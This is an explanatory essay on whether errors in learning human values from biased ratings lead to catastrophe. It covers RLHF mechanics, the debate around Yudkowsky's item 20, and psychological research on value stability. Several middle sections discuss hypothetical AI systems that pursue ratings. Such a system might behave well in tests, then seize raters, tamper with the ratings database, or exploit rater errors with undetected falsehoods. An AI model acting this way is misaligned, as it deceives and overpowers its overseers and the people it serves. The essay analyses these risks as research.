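# How stable human values are, and whether errors in learning them lead to catastrophe

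## What does it mean to call human values stable or fragile?

In an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the ratings people give it would kill those people. In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a character asks why biased ratings wouldn't just make the system perform slightly worse instead.

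The dispute is part of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want. Nobody has fully written down what people want, so developers have their systems learn it from human feedback, which contains mistakes. How much the mistakes matter depends partly on what human values are like. Some writers argue that a slightly wrong copy of human values should be tolerable, because people already disagree with their neighbours and change their minds, and societies still function. Others think the comparison fails because an AI with slightly wrong values could have the power to remake the world according to them, which no ordinary person has had.

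In this debate, a value is a lasting, general priority, such as fairness or security, while a moral judgment is a verdict on one act or outcome. Someone may care about fairness all her life and still judge the same inheritance dispute differently from one month to the next, so evidence that judgments change is not by itself evidence that values do.

### Three kinds of change

Researchers test how stable something is by slightly changing something else (a perturbation) and observing the effect. Writers on human values have had three quite different perturbations in mind.

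A person's values are stable under changes of circumstance if she ranks priorities such as security and fairness much the same after her circumstances change as she did before. Psychologists study this by comparing people's priorities before and after they emigrate, have a child or live through a war.

An experimenter can change how a question is presented while the person and her situation stay the same, for example by describing a medical decision in terms of lives saved and then lives lost, or by reversing the order of two dilemmas. This may mostly change her moral judgments.

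Finally, a description of a person's values can change while the person stays the same. Someone writes her values down slightly wrongly, or a machine learns them slightly wrongly, and a system then maximises the faulty description. Value fragility is the claim that a small error of this kind destroys most of the worth of the outcome. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) trace this use of "fragile" to a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky.

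Studies that vary a person's circumstances or the wording of a question measure how stable the person's values are. A study of faulty descriptions of those values has to measure how good the resulting world is, judged by the person's own unaltered values. Evidence that someone's values are stable therefore does little to show how good a world based on a faulty description of them would be.

Suppose a restaurant owner cares about two things, how many meals she serves and how satisfied her customers are. Her values are stable. She kept the same balance between the two when her rent doubled and when she moved to another city, and her answers reflect that balance whether a friend asks if she would serve fewer people to feed them better or feed people worse to serve more of them. She then hands the purchasing and cooking to an automated system with a fixed budget. The system's only error is the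 rate at which it trades meals against satisfaction. Its description of her values includes both aims and always counts more of either as an improvement, and its data on both are accurate.

Cross and colleagues, who devised the restaurant example, prove that this can be enough to produce a bad outcome. They look at every combination within the budget where the kitchen can't have more of one good without giving up some of the other, and show that each is ranked first by some description that rewards both goods. In one of these combinations, the kitchen makes as many meals as it can from the cheapest ingredients and sacrifices satisfaction completely. The owner would then get a restaurant she would hate, even though her values hadn't changed.

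The proof shows that such descriptions exist. It doesn't show how likely a training process is to produce one, and many wrong exchange rates would still produce a menu close to the owner's own choice. The example therefore shows that stable values don't guarantee safe outcomes, but not that small errors usually lead to disaster. Unstable values also need not lead to harm. For example, a diner whose tastes change every week is in no danger from a system that proposes a menu each morning and waits for her approval.

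### Fragility as a measure of sensitivity

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that people who debate whether value is fragile are often debating an incomplete question. He treats fragility as a measure of how strongly the desirability of the final outcome responds when someone alters the initial conditions in a certain way and a certain process then runs. A wine glass survives a fall onto carpet but shatters on stone, so whether it counts as fragile depends on the drop and the floor. Similarly, the claim that value is fragile has no definite meaning until its author specifies the starting state, the process and the kind of change.

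The starting state includes the society that a system enters. Turner's example is the recommender system, the software that chooses what people see on social media. If it had entered a society that already managed the effects of such software well, people would have given it less of their attention, and flaws in its training would have mattered less.

The process is whatever turns a description of values into an outcome. If a flawed measure ranks a thousand possible menus and puts one disastrous menu at the top, a maximiser picks the disaster every time. A quantilizer, which chooses at random from some top fraction of the options, uses the same measure but picks the disaster one time in a hundred if that fraction is a tenth.

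A description of human values can be slightly off everywhere, or exactly right almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. If options are scored from 0 to 100 and the description is never off by more than one point, the option it ranks highest is at most two points worse than the true best. A description with a single large error has no such limit, because the maximiser may choose the very option that the description gets wrong. In ordinary speech, both descriptions are "slightly wrong". Other participants in the discussion that Turner was reviewing thought the word "slightly" was itself the difficulty, because two outcomes that a person would call similar may be far apart in a neural network's internal representation, and two that a person would call different may be close together.

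Turner's point explains why the two sides so often misunderstand each other. People who picture a single system that quickly takes control and maximises a fixed goal call value fragile, while those who picture many weaker systems that people keep correcting call it robust. They may agree completely about human values and the size of the error. Turner's point also weakens the comforting comparison with neighbours who disagree. Ordinary moral differences do little damage when each person has limited power and others push back, but the argument about AI concerns a world where those conditions might not hold.

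### From ratings to a reward model

Current language models learn most of their description of values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers train a model to predict text from a very large collection, then train it further on good answers that people have written. They then ask people to compare answers, because choosing between two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one. In one example from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons, the question was who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and recommended checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. Preference data consists of many thousands of such choices.

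Developers use preference data to fit a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the score. They often build it out of a language model by removing the last layer, which produces words, and putting in its place one that produces a number. Since the data contain choices and no scores, the developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

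P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Say A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then r(B) − r(A) is −1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a rater picks A is 1/1.37, or 73%. With equal scores the probability is 50%, and with a gap of three points it is about 95%. Fitting works backwards from the choices. The fitting procedure adjusts the scores until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, so if 73 of 100 raters chose A, the best-fitting gap is about one point.

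The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 predict the same choices as scores of 2 and 1. Preference data can therefore show that one answer is better than another without showing whether either is good.

With the reward model in hand, developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. If they did only this, Liu and colleagues warn, the model could drift far from its earlier behaviour and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and what they maximise is

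average score − τ × (distance from starting behaviour)

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from their starting values. The number τ (tau) sets the weight of the penalty.

The ideal solution to this problem is to multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(score/τ), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and their scores differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when τ is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when τ is 0.1. The penalty therefore controls optimisation pressure, meaning how hard, and over how many options, a system searches for a high score. Cross and colleagues use the same expression, with k in place of 1/τ, as an example of an optimiser, and their theorems describe what happens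 as k grows without limit. Developers who keep a penalty in place stop at a finite k, which is one reason to be careful about applying those theorems to present-day training.

Some newer methods, the best known being direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. They still use the Bradley-Terry formula and a reference model, so an error in the ratings can also reach the final system through these methods.

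### Random and systematic error

Mistakes in ratings are random if they cancel out over many ratings, and systematic if they consistently favour the same kind of answer. Suppose all raters prefer A to B, but one click in five is a slip. Out of 1,000 ratings, about 800 favour A, and the reward model still scores A higher, though by less than it should. Collecting more ratings makes that order more certain. Now suppose B is a confidently stated falsehood, and 60% of raters believe it and prefer it to A. The model then scores B about 0.4 points above A, and collecting a million ratings instead of a thousand only makes the estimate of that gap more precise.

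Neural networks cope very well with random errors in their training data. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, David Rolnick and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test set, after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correct one. The networks still classified more than 90% of the test images correctly. Random labels are spread across all ten digits, so the correct digit remains the most common label for each kind of image. Davis's sceptical character cites such findings and says they depend on the correct label being slightly more common than the most common wrong one. The raters who fall for the falsehood violate that condition. Yudkowsky's argument is about systematic errors, so the MNIST result answers it only where the bias is too weak to make a wrong label more common than the correct one.

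Raters can also disagree without any of them making an error. The basic formula assumes that all raters share one set of scores. Liu and colleagues point out that real raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the fitted scores. If 60% of raters like blunt answers and 40% like gentle ones, a reward model with one score per answer will favour blunt answers for everybody.

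### Three grades of bad outcome

"Catastrophe" covers outcomes of very different severity. An irreversible catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of control over the future. A value shortfall is a future that may be good but achieves only a small part of the best achievable value. For example, a contented civilisation that stays on one planet when it could have settled many is a severe shortfall on some moral views and no loss on others. Correctable harm is damage that people notice and can stop or repair, as when a company withdraws a chatbot that has started flattering its users. The difference between correctable harm and irreversible catastrophe is whether anyone gets another try, and Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to having to succeed on the first attempt with a system powerful enough to kill everyone.

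Writers often shift between these grades. Much of Yudkowsky's MIRI essay is about extinction, and he counts alignment as solved if anyone survives. Near the end, he predicts that self-replicating probes will turn every reachable galaxy into something "of insignificant value", which is a claim about how much value the future contains. He expects both outcomes, but they need separate support. Someone could accept that a misaligned system would waste the galaxies and still doubt that it would kill the people on Earth.

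Cross and colleagues call a description of values catastrophic if maximising it ever harder drives expected human value down to the lowest level available in their model. In their railway example that level is a collision between two trains, while in the paper's closing sentence they write of "a valueless future". The question in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, by contrast, goes straight from "a small performance reduction" to death, and leaves out the futures in which everyone lives but most of what could have been worthwhile never happens.

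## Why might biased human ratings lead to disaster?

Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI, *AGI Ruin* (2022), is a numbered list of reasons to expect that AI systems much smarter than people will kill everyone. Item 20 deals with human feedback. It takes up a single paragraph, which combines four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who rate outputs make systematic errors, and the errors are regular enough to describe briefly.
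2. The best predictor of their ratings will therefore predict their errors too.
3. The trained system pursues whatever predicts high ratings.
4. The system is powerful enough to reach situations where high ratings and people's real wants come far apart.

The conclusion is that the raters die.

In item 20 of his list, Yudkowsky asserts that human raters err and that a good predictor copies their errors. He writes that the ratings would be deadly if a system perfectly learned and perfectly maximised them, but elsewhere in the list he doubts that training produces such systems. He argues in item 16 that even training very hard on an exact target doesn't make a system keep pursuing that target in new conditions. His evidence is evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes without making this their aim. Item 20 is therefore a reply only to the hope that AI would be safe if developers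 could get a system to pursue exactly what the feedback rewards.

Yudkowsky doesn't think disaster is inevitable. He thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple methods that turn out to work. He expects disaster because people don't have that textbook and, in his view, will get only one try with a dangerously capable system.

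He and Nate Soares kept the argument conditional in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its central claim that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". In an online supplement to the book, *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they say developers would not have to load human values into a machine perfectly. They think humanity could in principle learn to build a system whose goal instead refers to people and to whatever those people are trying to do.

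They also think that a near miss would probably be catastrophic, and that a system which acts nicely 95% of the time needn't be 95% nice. Their example of a near miss is a superintelligence that shares every human value except the taste for novelty, and so repeats the same best day forever. They don't expect this outcome. People might survive in it, so the example describes a future far less valuable than it could have been, but gives little support to the prediction of extinction.

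### How wrong are the ratings?

In 2023 Eli Tyre reread Yudkowsky's list and didn't understand item 20. He asked John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, to explain it, and they published the exchange as *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Tyre accepted that ratings are biased. He expected a reward model to be wrong in some places and people to lose some value as a result, but he couldn't see why that would kill anyone.

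Wentworth thought human ratings were wildly wrong about what people want in many situations, so he found the word "bias" misleading because it suggests data that are nearly right. He began with small everyday cases, some of which he recalled from psychology he had read years before. A visitor to a theme park spends 95% of the day in queues, but they make up perhaps 30% of what he remembers. People underestimate how much a long commute will bother them and overestimate how long an injury or a bereavement will make them unhappy. If a researcher asks people how happy they expect to be, how happy they are at the time and how happy they remember being, the answers match poorly.

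A commenter on the dialogue gave a more worrying example. When a survey asks how much people would spend to save one child from leukaemia, most will refuse to name a limit, because any limit sounds heartless. No society could act on that answer, and a machine that took it literally would sacrifice everything else to save the child.

Similar problems affect the people who rate chatbots. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), called the reward model "just a vibe check". It gives high scores to the kinds of answers people tend to like, whether or not they solve the problem. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on learning from human feedback, describes a more basic difficulty. A single score can represent someone's preferences only if those preferences obey certain axioms, such as transitivity (a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). According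 to the lecture, raters satisfy essentially none of these axioms, because their preferences drift during the work and depend on context and framing. Drift may average out over many raters, but the effect of a framing won't if every rater sees the same one.

This evidence supports the premise that raters err systematically, but it doesn't show that the errors are enormous. Someone who remembers a theme park too fondly wastes a day going back, and Wentworth himself presented these cases as much smaller than the ones that worried him.

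### How a predictor picks up the errors

When most raters believe a falsehood, the reward model scores it above the truth. It can also learn the raters' habits. If they usually choose wrong answers with detailed references, which nobody has time to check, over correct but plain ones, a reward model that favours references predicts their choices better than one that favours correctness. A better learning method doesn't help, because it predicts the raters' choices more closely. This is why Yudkowsky calls the problem a fact about the environment rather than about the optimiser.

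The point holds almost by definition for a perfect predictor, but Zack Davis has questioned whether it describes the networks that developers train. He borrows a distinction that Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, drew in 2015 between two ways to label videos. A program can predict which label a person would give, or it can recognise objects in roughly the way a person does. Both methods give the same results on ordinary videos. But suppose a video shows only a written offer of $100 for the label "apple". A program that predicts people's labels may well answer "apple", because a person might take the money, while a program that recognises objects won't.

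Davis thinks language models have mostly learned to reason as people do, by imitating what people write. He thinks the kind of program a given training method produces is an empirical question. Wentworth replied in the voice of the pessimist from Davis's dialogue, and warned that he wouldn't necessarily say all of it himself. He argued that bribery is easy to understand, and that a model that has read the internet already has what it needs to predict how raters go wrong, so imitating human writing should make their errors easier to exploit.

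### When is an approximation harmless?

An error that a reward model learns from its raters is not necessarily deadly. Wentworth agreed with Tyre that a reward model can be slightly wrong without doing much harm if it is roughly right everywhere. A maximiser then has no badly overrated option to choose. Wentworth also allowed that larger errors may be harmless when they concern outcomes that both the reward model and people score very low, since a maximiser has little reason to choose those.

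Goodhart's law is that a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants, tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. Wentworth attributes this to failures of generalisation, where a proxy that works on familiar cases goes badly wrong on new ones. Tyre at first disagreed. At 20 he had decided to maximise the number of pages he read each day, and he soon drifted towards lighter, faster books. The measure seemed to him to have been imprecise from the start.

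Yet his example also fits Wentworth's account. Among the books Tyre was already reading, more pages probably meant more learning. The page count became badly misleading when he began to choose between hard books and easy ones, a choice his own rule encouraged.

Much then depends on what "everywhere" includes. Tyre pointed out that some situations are so unlikely that errors about them wouldn't matter. But he added that nobody could say in advance which situations were safe to ignore, because a very capable system would create options that nobody had thought of.

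Tyre still saw a way to avoid disaster. Someone could show a powerful AI a trillion examples of what he calls happiness, such as picnics, rainy days with a book and hard work on a project, together with near misses like a camping trip that the camper hates. Because Tyre's own idea of happiness is vague, the system would only have to stay within a region, and enough examples might mark that region's limits on every dimension that matters. If the system then decided that happy people should live as computer emulations, Tyre would accept the result. He would be horrified by a world of figures that act as if they are having fun but experience nothing, and he hoped the examples would rule that out.

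Wentworth objected that someone who doesn't know which of several things she wants won't be satisfied with just any of them. In his example, Alice asks for a "flurgle", which might mean a chair, a petunia or a volcano, and Bob gives her a petunia. Tyre replied that a trillion examples carry far more information than one strange word, and compared them to a million rounds of twenty questions.

That seems right, but it also matters what the questions are about. In ordinary examples of happy people, the people both behave happily and feel happy, so even a trillion examples can't show which of the two counts. Somebody would have to think of the performers who behave happily without feeling it, and add them as counterexamples. Tyre thought of them, but a more capable system might find possibilities he missed.

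Wentworth was less worried about this than Tyre expected. He said things might turn out all right if developers got a system to pursue the human concept of happiness, but he doubted that training on ratings would achieve that.

### Having a concept and pursuing it

A system has a concept of happiness if it uses the concept to make sense of the world, such as to predict what a miserable character in a novel will do next. It pursues happiness if it plans by searching for actions that make people happy. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Wentworth guesses that a capable AI would form a concept of happiness much like the human one, even without labelled examples, but wouldn't pursue happiness. He adds that Yudkowsky would probably expect the AI neither to form such a concept nor to pursue happiness.

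He argues that a system that is good at predicting the world will also form a concept of the rating process. Whenever a rater prefers a pleasing falsehood to the truth, a system that pursues high ratings does better than one that pursues what the rater really wants, so training reinforces the pursuit of ratings. Everyday biases are enough to cause this, even if they aren't dangerous in themselves, because they only have to favor the first aim over the second.

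Once the system has more power, its behavior depends on how it represents the rating process. If it represents the process as a person looking at a few snapshots of the world, it would perfect whatever appears in those snapshots and use the rest of the universe to do so. If it represents the process as the actual raters, it might lock them into mechanical suits that keep pressing the thumbs-up button. If it represents the process as the database that stores the ratings, it might fill the database with approvals.

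Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, is more hopeful because of how well language models grasp human values. One reader summarized his argument as saying that GPT-4 understood human values about as well as a person in the 85th percentile, a summary Barnett found reasonably accurate. Barnett thinks this gives developers an explicit description of human values that a computer can consult easily. They can use it to give feedback during training instead of measures that plainly miss much of what people care about. If he is right, the errors in the feedback may be much smaller than Wentworth supposes.

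Critics answer that understanding values isn't the same as pursuing them. The pessimist in Davis's dialogue compares AI to a genie that knows what people want but doesn't care. Barnett accepts the distinction, and he has never claimed that MIRI's researchers expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. His claim is about whether developers can obtain a usable description of human values, which he remembers MIRI treating as a serious obstacle. The genie comparison doesn't refute that claim, but it makes it less reassuring. A model that judges everyday cases well can improve the ratings, but its judgment doesn't determine what another system trained on those ratings will pursue. A hard search for high scores may also turn up unusual cases that the model judges badly.

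Alex Turner denies that training generally makes a system pursue its score. In a post on his website, TurnTrout, he criticises several items near item 20 on Yudkowsky's list. His objections also apply to item 20, though he doesn't discuss it by name. He thinks of reward as a chisel that shapes how a system thinks, and believes it is a mistake to treat reward as a statement of the system's goal. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat when it lifts its front paws. She doesn't care about lifted paws for their own sake, but the treat makes the dog more likely to take the next step.

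Turner adds that nobody knows how to make a trained system care about its reward data either, so pessimists can't assume it will. He also thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to rely on an analogy with evolution, which is only loosely similar to AI training. The reward circuits in a human brain are a closer match, and billions of people with such circuits have grown up to value many things besides reward.

In another essay on TurnTrout, Turner imagines a mother whose child is getting into trouble at school. She could make the child care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or she could make him care about working hard. A very clever child who cared about her judgment would look for plans that fool her, so she would have to judge every plan he could imagine correctly. A child who cared about working hard would have no reason to look for such plans, because fooling his mother gets no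 work done.

On this view, the child's values don't need to be flawless. Turner compares a person's liking for sweets to thousands of small habits. A person who lost one of them, such as salivating when she hears the word "sweets", would still like sweets.

Turner concedes that a system which maximises an imperfect evaluation will exploit it. He and Yudkowsky therefore agree about much of the conditional claim in item 20, but disagree about whether training is likely to produce such a system. The story of the two children can't settle this, because a mother can reward only what she sees, and both children might behave the same while she is watching. Turner himself says the main difficulty is that training might instil values nobody wanted.

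One commenter on the dialogue between Tyre and Wentworth thought Turner's arguments made sense for systems trained like ChatGPT, but not for systems that find new information on their own and build on it. If the commenter is right, the two sides disagree partly because they have different kinds of AI in mind.

### Why good behaviour in tests might not last

Tyre thought training would rule out the mechanical suits. Developers could put the system in a simulation, watch whether it seizes the simulated people, and penalise it heavily if it does. Wentworth replied that a system which pursues ratings and understands its own training would pass this test. It would leave the simulated people alone because the real raters would see it seize them and mark it down. After its release, it could seize the real raters and secure excellent ratings. Its aim would be the same in both cases. An accurate model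 of where ratings come from is enough to produce this behaviour, even if the system doesn't plan ahead for its release or set out to deceive anyone.

Tyre wondered whether simple lessons from early in training might survive, since a system could learn that hurting people is bad long before it had any detailed idea of who was rating it. He noticed that this required just the right amount of generalisation. If the system generalises too little, it might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but still be willing to use birch-handled ones. A system that generalises too much will treat each lesson as a clue about its raters, and will stop following the rule against stabbing once they can no longer object.

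Wentworth responded that general intelligence depends mainly on modelling the world and searching for plans, and much less on fixed urges. He therefore expected AI systems to keep fewer such urges than people have, though he thought this might depend on whether a system became powerful during training or only after its release. Tyre wasn't sure, because GPT-4 was already fairly general and looked to him more like a pile of overlapping rules of thumb. He was also somewhat encouraged that evolution gave people a desire for status that still works in careers that didn't exist when the desire evolved. In the end he accepted Wentworth's account as a good guess about superintelligence, but expected the future to be strange in ways he hadn't predicted.

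### What all-knowing raters would fix

Tyre asked whether the problem would go away if the raters knew everything. Wentworth said that, roughly speaking, it would. Such raters would never prefer a pleasing falsehood, so a system that pursued ratings would do no better in training than one that pursued people's happiness, but also no worse. Which aim the system acquired would therefore depend on other influences on training. The difference could still matter afterwards, because a system that pursues ratings, unlike one that pursues people's happiness, has a reason to take over the database.

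Bias therefore accounts for only part of the danger. It makes a system more likely to pursue ratings, but a system might do so even if the ratings were unbiased.

No rater knows everything, so Tyre suggested that raters might only need to know what the system knows. Alignment researchers call getting at that information "eliciting latent knowledge", and nobody in the dialogue claims to have solved it. Wentworth thought a complete solution might make the ratings safe enough, though he wasn't confident. Raters could still miss a harmful side effect if the system hadn't considered it, and training might favour systems that never consider the side effects people would dislike. In any case, he said, developers with that much insight into a system should set its aim directly instead of hoping that ratings would do it.

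### Why death and not a small loss?

Davis's dialogue leaves open why biased ratings should lead to death rather than a small drop in performance, which seems the more natural result. Part of the answer is that the biases that push a system towards pursuing ratings, such as a weakness for flattery or impressive references, only reduce accuracy somewhat. The deadly problem is that a rating is a physical record, and a powerful enough system could produce that record without doing anything for the people who were supposed to give the rating.

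In items 18 and 19 of the MIRI essay, just before he turns to biased raters, Yudkowsky argues that a system that strongly optimised its reward signal would do best to kill everyone before they knew they were in a conflict, and then control the signal for good. Living people might take the signal back, and they also use matter and energy that the system could put to other purposes. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue more generally that flourishing people are rarely the most efficient means to an end, so people will flourish in a future controlled by a superintelligence only if it cares specifically about their flourishing.

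The risk of disaster depends heavily on how many plans a system considers. Suppose one plan in a million would secure high ratings by taking control of their source. A system that considers ten plans has about one chance in 100,000 of finding such a plan, while a system that considers ten million will find ten on average. To cause a disaster, the system must also be able to carry out one of these plans against people trying to stop it. If it tries and fails, the harm can be corrected, at least if someone notices.

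Davis doubts that language models search in this way. In his exchange with Wentworth, he pointed out that GPT-4 could list bribery among the ways to influence a rater, yet didn't seem to try it. He thought this was because training on ratings had only slightly adjusted a model that imitated human writing, so the model repeated the kinds of behaviour that had earned approval rather than searching for whatever would earn the most. He expected some flattery from such systems and thought it a real problem, but much less frightening than threats or bribes. He also said that he would be very nervous if developers produced powerful general AI by reinforcement learning alone, which means training on rewards with no imitation to start from. His argument is therefore less reassuring the more developers rely on rewards.

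Wentworth, again speaking for the pessimist, replied that threats and empty promises work less well on raters than tricks do, and that the best tricks are the ones nobody notices. Raters may reward a falsehood that even the experts believe, or advice that helps at first and does terrible damage decades later, as leaded petrol did. Developers can't correct a failure they don't see. The flawed systems might then provide the feedback for far more powerful ones, so a series of small errors could end in catastrophe without any early attempt to seize control. This version of the argument needs support at each step, because an error may go unnoticed for a long time without growing.

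### What evidence would bear on the argument?

Researchers can measure raters' errors directly by asking people to rate answers quickly, then giving the same people or a group of experts enough time and the right tools to check the answers. If most of the corrections are in the same direction, the original errors were systematic. The size of the errors matters as much as their direction, since Tyre and Wentworth agreed that people were biased but disagreed about how much harm the bias would do.

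By definition, a perfect predictor of ratings will reproduce the raters' errors. Researchers can test how close real reward models come to this by training them on ratings with a known bias, testing them on new cases where the biased answer and the correct one differ, and repeating the test with larger models. They need a standard of correctness better than the training ratings. Wentworth has warned that if the same kind of raters also judge the results, any error they can't see will count as a success.

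It is harder to observe what a system pursues. Behaviour in training can't show whether a system pursues happy people or high ratings as long as the two coincide. Researchers would have to look at situations where they don't, particularly ones where the system has good reason to believe that nobody is rating it. If the system ignored an easy opportunity to control its own ratings, that would be evidence for Turner's view, unless it had recognised the situation as a test. Researchers could get more direct evidence from inside the network if they learned to identify what its planning process searches for.

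The claim that a system will be strong enough to kill everyone is a forecast. Experimenters can increase the optimisation pressure on a reward model and measure when people's real satisfaction begins to fall, which shows whether ratings diverge from what people want. But they can't safely test whether a system would kill people if it could, so Yudkowsky and Davis both have to extrapolate from weaker systems. A long series of failures that people notice and repair is compatible with either view.

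## How much do people's values change over the years and after upheavals?

One reply to the argument about biased ratings is that human values shift all the time without disaster. Psychologists and sociologists have measured these shifts by questioning the same people again after months or years. Adults' values change fairly little over a few years, and teenagers' values change more. Public opinion can change a great deal over decades, partly because younger people replace older ones.

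### Schwartz's circle of values

Most of the psychological studies use a theory that Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It arranges ten basic values in a circle, in this order: universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (care for people close to oneself), conformity, tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction (independent thought and action). Neighbouring values share a motive, and values on opposite sides conflict.

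Schwartz also divided the circle into four groups. Self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence) lies opposite self-enhancement (power and achievement). Conservation, meaning keeping things as they are, covers conformity, tradition and security. It lies opposite openness to change, which includes stimulation and self-direction. Hedonism lies on the border between openness and self-enhancement.

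In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues give the example of an employee whose boss asks her to do something she objects to. Complying serves conformity and security but goes against self-direction, and refusing does the reverse. Schwartz's explanation for why most people lean one way is that someone who cared strongly about both sides would face this conflict repeatedly. Schwartz's circle of values describes a tendency, and only one of the 40 samples he examined matched it perfectly.

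Researchers often measure these values by showing people short portraits, such as "She likes surprises", and asking how similar they are to the person described. In another questionnaire, people rate 56 items, such as equality, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Some people rate everything highly, so researchers usually subtract each person's average from their ratings. Suppose Ann rates security 6 and her average rating is 5, while Ben rates it 5 and averages 3. Security is a higher priority for Ben, even though his rating is lower, because it is two points above his average and Ann's is only one point above hers.

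### Three kinds of stability

Rank-order stability is how closely people keep their position relative to one another. Researchers report it as a correlation, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same relative position and 0 if earlier scores don't help predict later ones. They can also compare a value's average importance in the whole group at two times, or check whether one person still ranks her ten values in the same order.

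These measures can give different answers. If a series of burglaries raised everyone's security score by one point, the average would change but the rank-order correlation would be 1. If half a town became more religious and the other half less, the average importance of tradition might stay the same even though people's ranks changed greatly. A system that acts on someone's behalf mostly needs to know the order of that person's own priorities, because it has to make trade-offs between them. Most research on value change has looked at group averages instead.

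### What long-running studies have found

Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) measured all three in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*. They questioned 270 people, aged 20 to 28, three times, four years apart. The average rank-order correlation was 0.69 over the first interval and 0.77 over the second. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.69 means that in about 74% of pairs of people, the one who cared more about a value at the start still cares more four years later. At 0.77 the figure is 78%, and chance would give 50%.

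On average, the group also came to value conservation, self-transcendence and power more and achievement less, while openness to change stayed level. Most participants kept their priorities in a fairly stable order. For three-quarters of them, the correlation between their earlier and later rankings was above 0.45 in the first four years and above 0.61 in the next four. The remaining quarter had lower correlations, so some people reordered their priorities considerably.

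For *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (2016), Milfont, Milojev and Sibley followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years. They called value priorities "highly stable", except for women's conservation values, whose stability peaked at age 50 and then fell. Other researchers have described the same results as showing moderate stability.

Smallenbroek and Stanciu write in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* that average ratings in New Zealand fell for all four groups of values. Priorities are relative, so they can't all fall at once. Part of the decline may only reflect people giving lower ratings in general when they answered the questionnaire again.

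Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed data from 2008 to 2019 on 10,860 adults aged 25 to 70 in a Dutch panel, a group of people who answer the same survey repeatedly. People's values kept changing until late adulthood, but changed more in the younger age groups. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, an earlier study of the same panel by Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, followed 1,599 people for twelve years. Universalism and self-direction became more important to them over time, while the importance of conformity and achievement didn't change. Smallenbroek and Stanciu warned that this smaller sample included only people who had answered every survey, and that people with strong social values may be more willing to do so.

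Americans also became less focused on themselves as they aged. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* (Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 864 adults up to four times, about a year apart. Materialism and narrow self-interest declined, and concern for the wider community grew. Participants' rankings relative to one another on values were nearly as stable as their rankings on personality traits. About a third of the participants had dropped out by the last survey, so the results may best describe the more conscientious ones.

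Adolescents' values change more than those of the young adults. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, questioned 465 students four times between the ages of 15 and 18, using a newer version of Schwartz's theory with 19 narrower values. Over three years, rank-order correlations ranged from 0.30 for independence of action to 0.56 for obeying rules. Part of the difference between the two groups may come from the questionnaires, since narrower values are harder to measure precisely.

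Each student's earlier and later rankings of the 19 values had an average correlation of 0.66. But strangers' rankings also tend to be similar, because most people put benevolence above power. When the researchers removed the typical ranking to isolate what was distinctive about each student, the correlation fell to 0.45. Some of the stability in young adults' rankings may likewise reflect priorities that nearly everyone shares.

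*Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 samples, with 7,126 children and adolescents in total. Those whose priorities fitted the circle poorly at the start changed their priorities more afterwards. The researchers think that people revise conflicting priorities because such priorities are hard to live by. Careless answers could also produce part of this pattern, since a child who ticks boxes at random will fit the circle badly and give different answers next time.

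### How much of the change is measurement error?

Even if someone's values stay exactly the same, her scores will vary a little because she misreads an item or hesitates between two answers. Such random errors lower the correlation between two surveys. Researchers estimate a questionnaire's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error, and correct for it:

true correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability at time 1 × reliability at time 2)

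If the observed correlation is 0.60, a typical figure for adults over two years, and the reliability is 0.70 both times, the corrected correlation is 0.60/√(0.70 × 0.70), or about 0.86. The chance that two people keep their order rises from about 70% to 83%, so a large part of the apparent change was measurement error.

The correction for measurement error depends heavily on the reliability estimate. In a sample of 811 high-school students, Bardi and colleagues report a reliability of only 0.47 for tradition, while the observed correlations over nine months were at least 0.58 for every value. Dividing 0.58 by 0.47 gives a corrected correlation for tradition of at least 1.23, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The usual reliability estimate measures how well the items for one value agree with each other, so it can be too low when a value covers several different things that are each stable.

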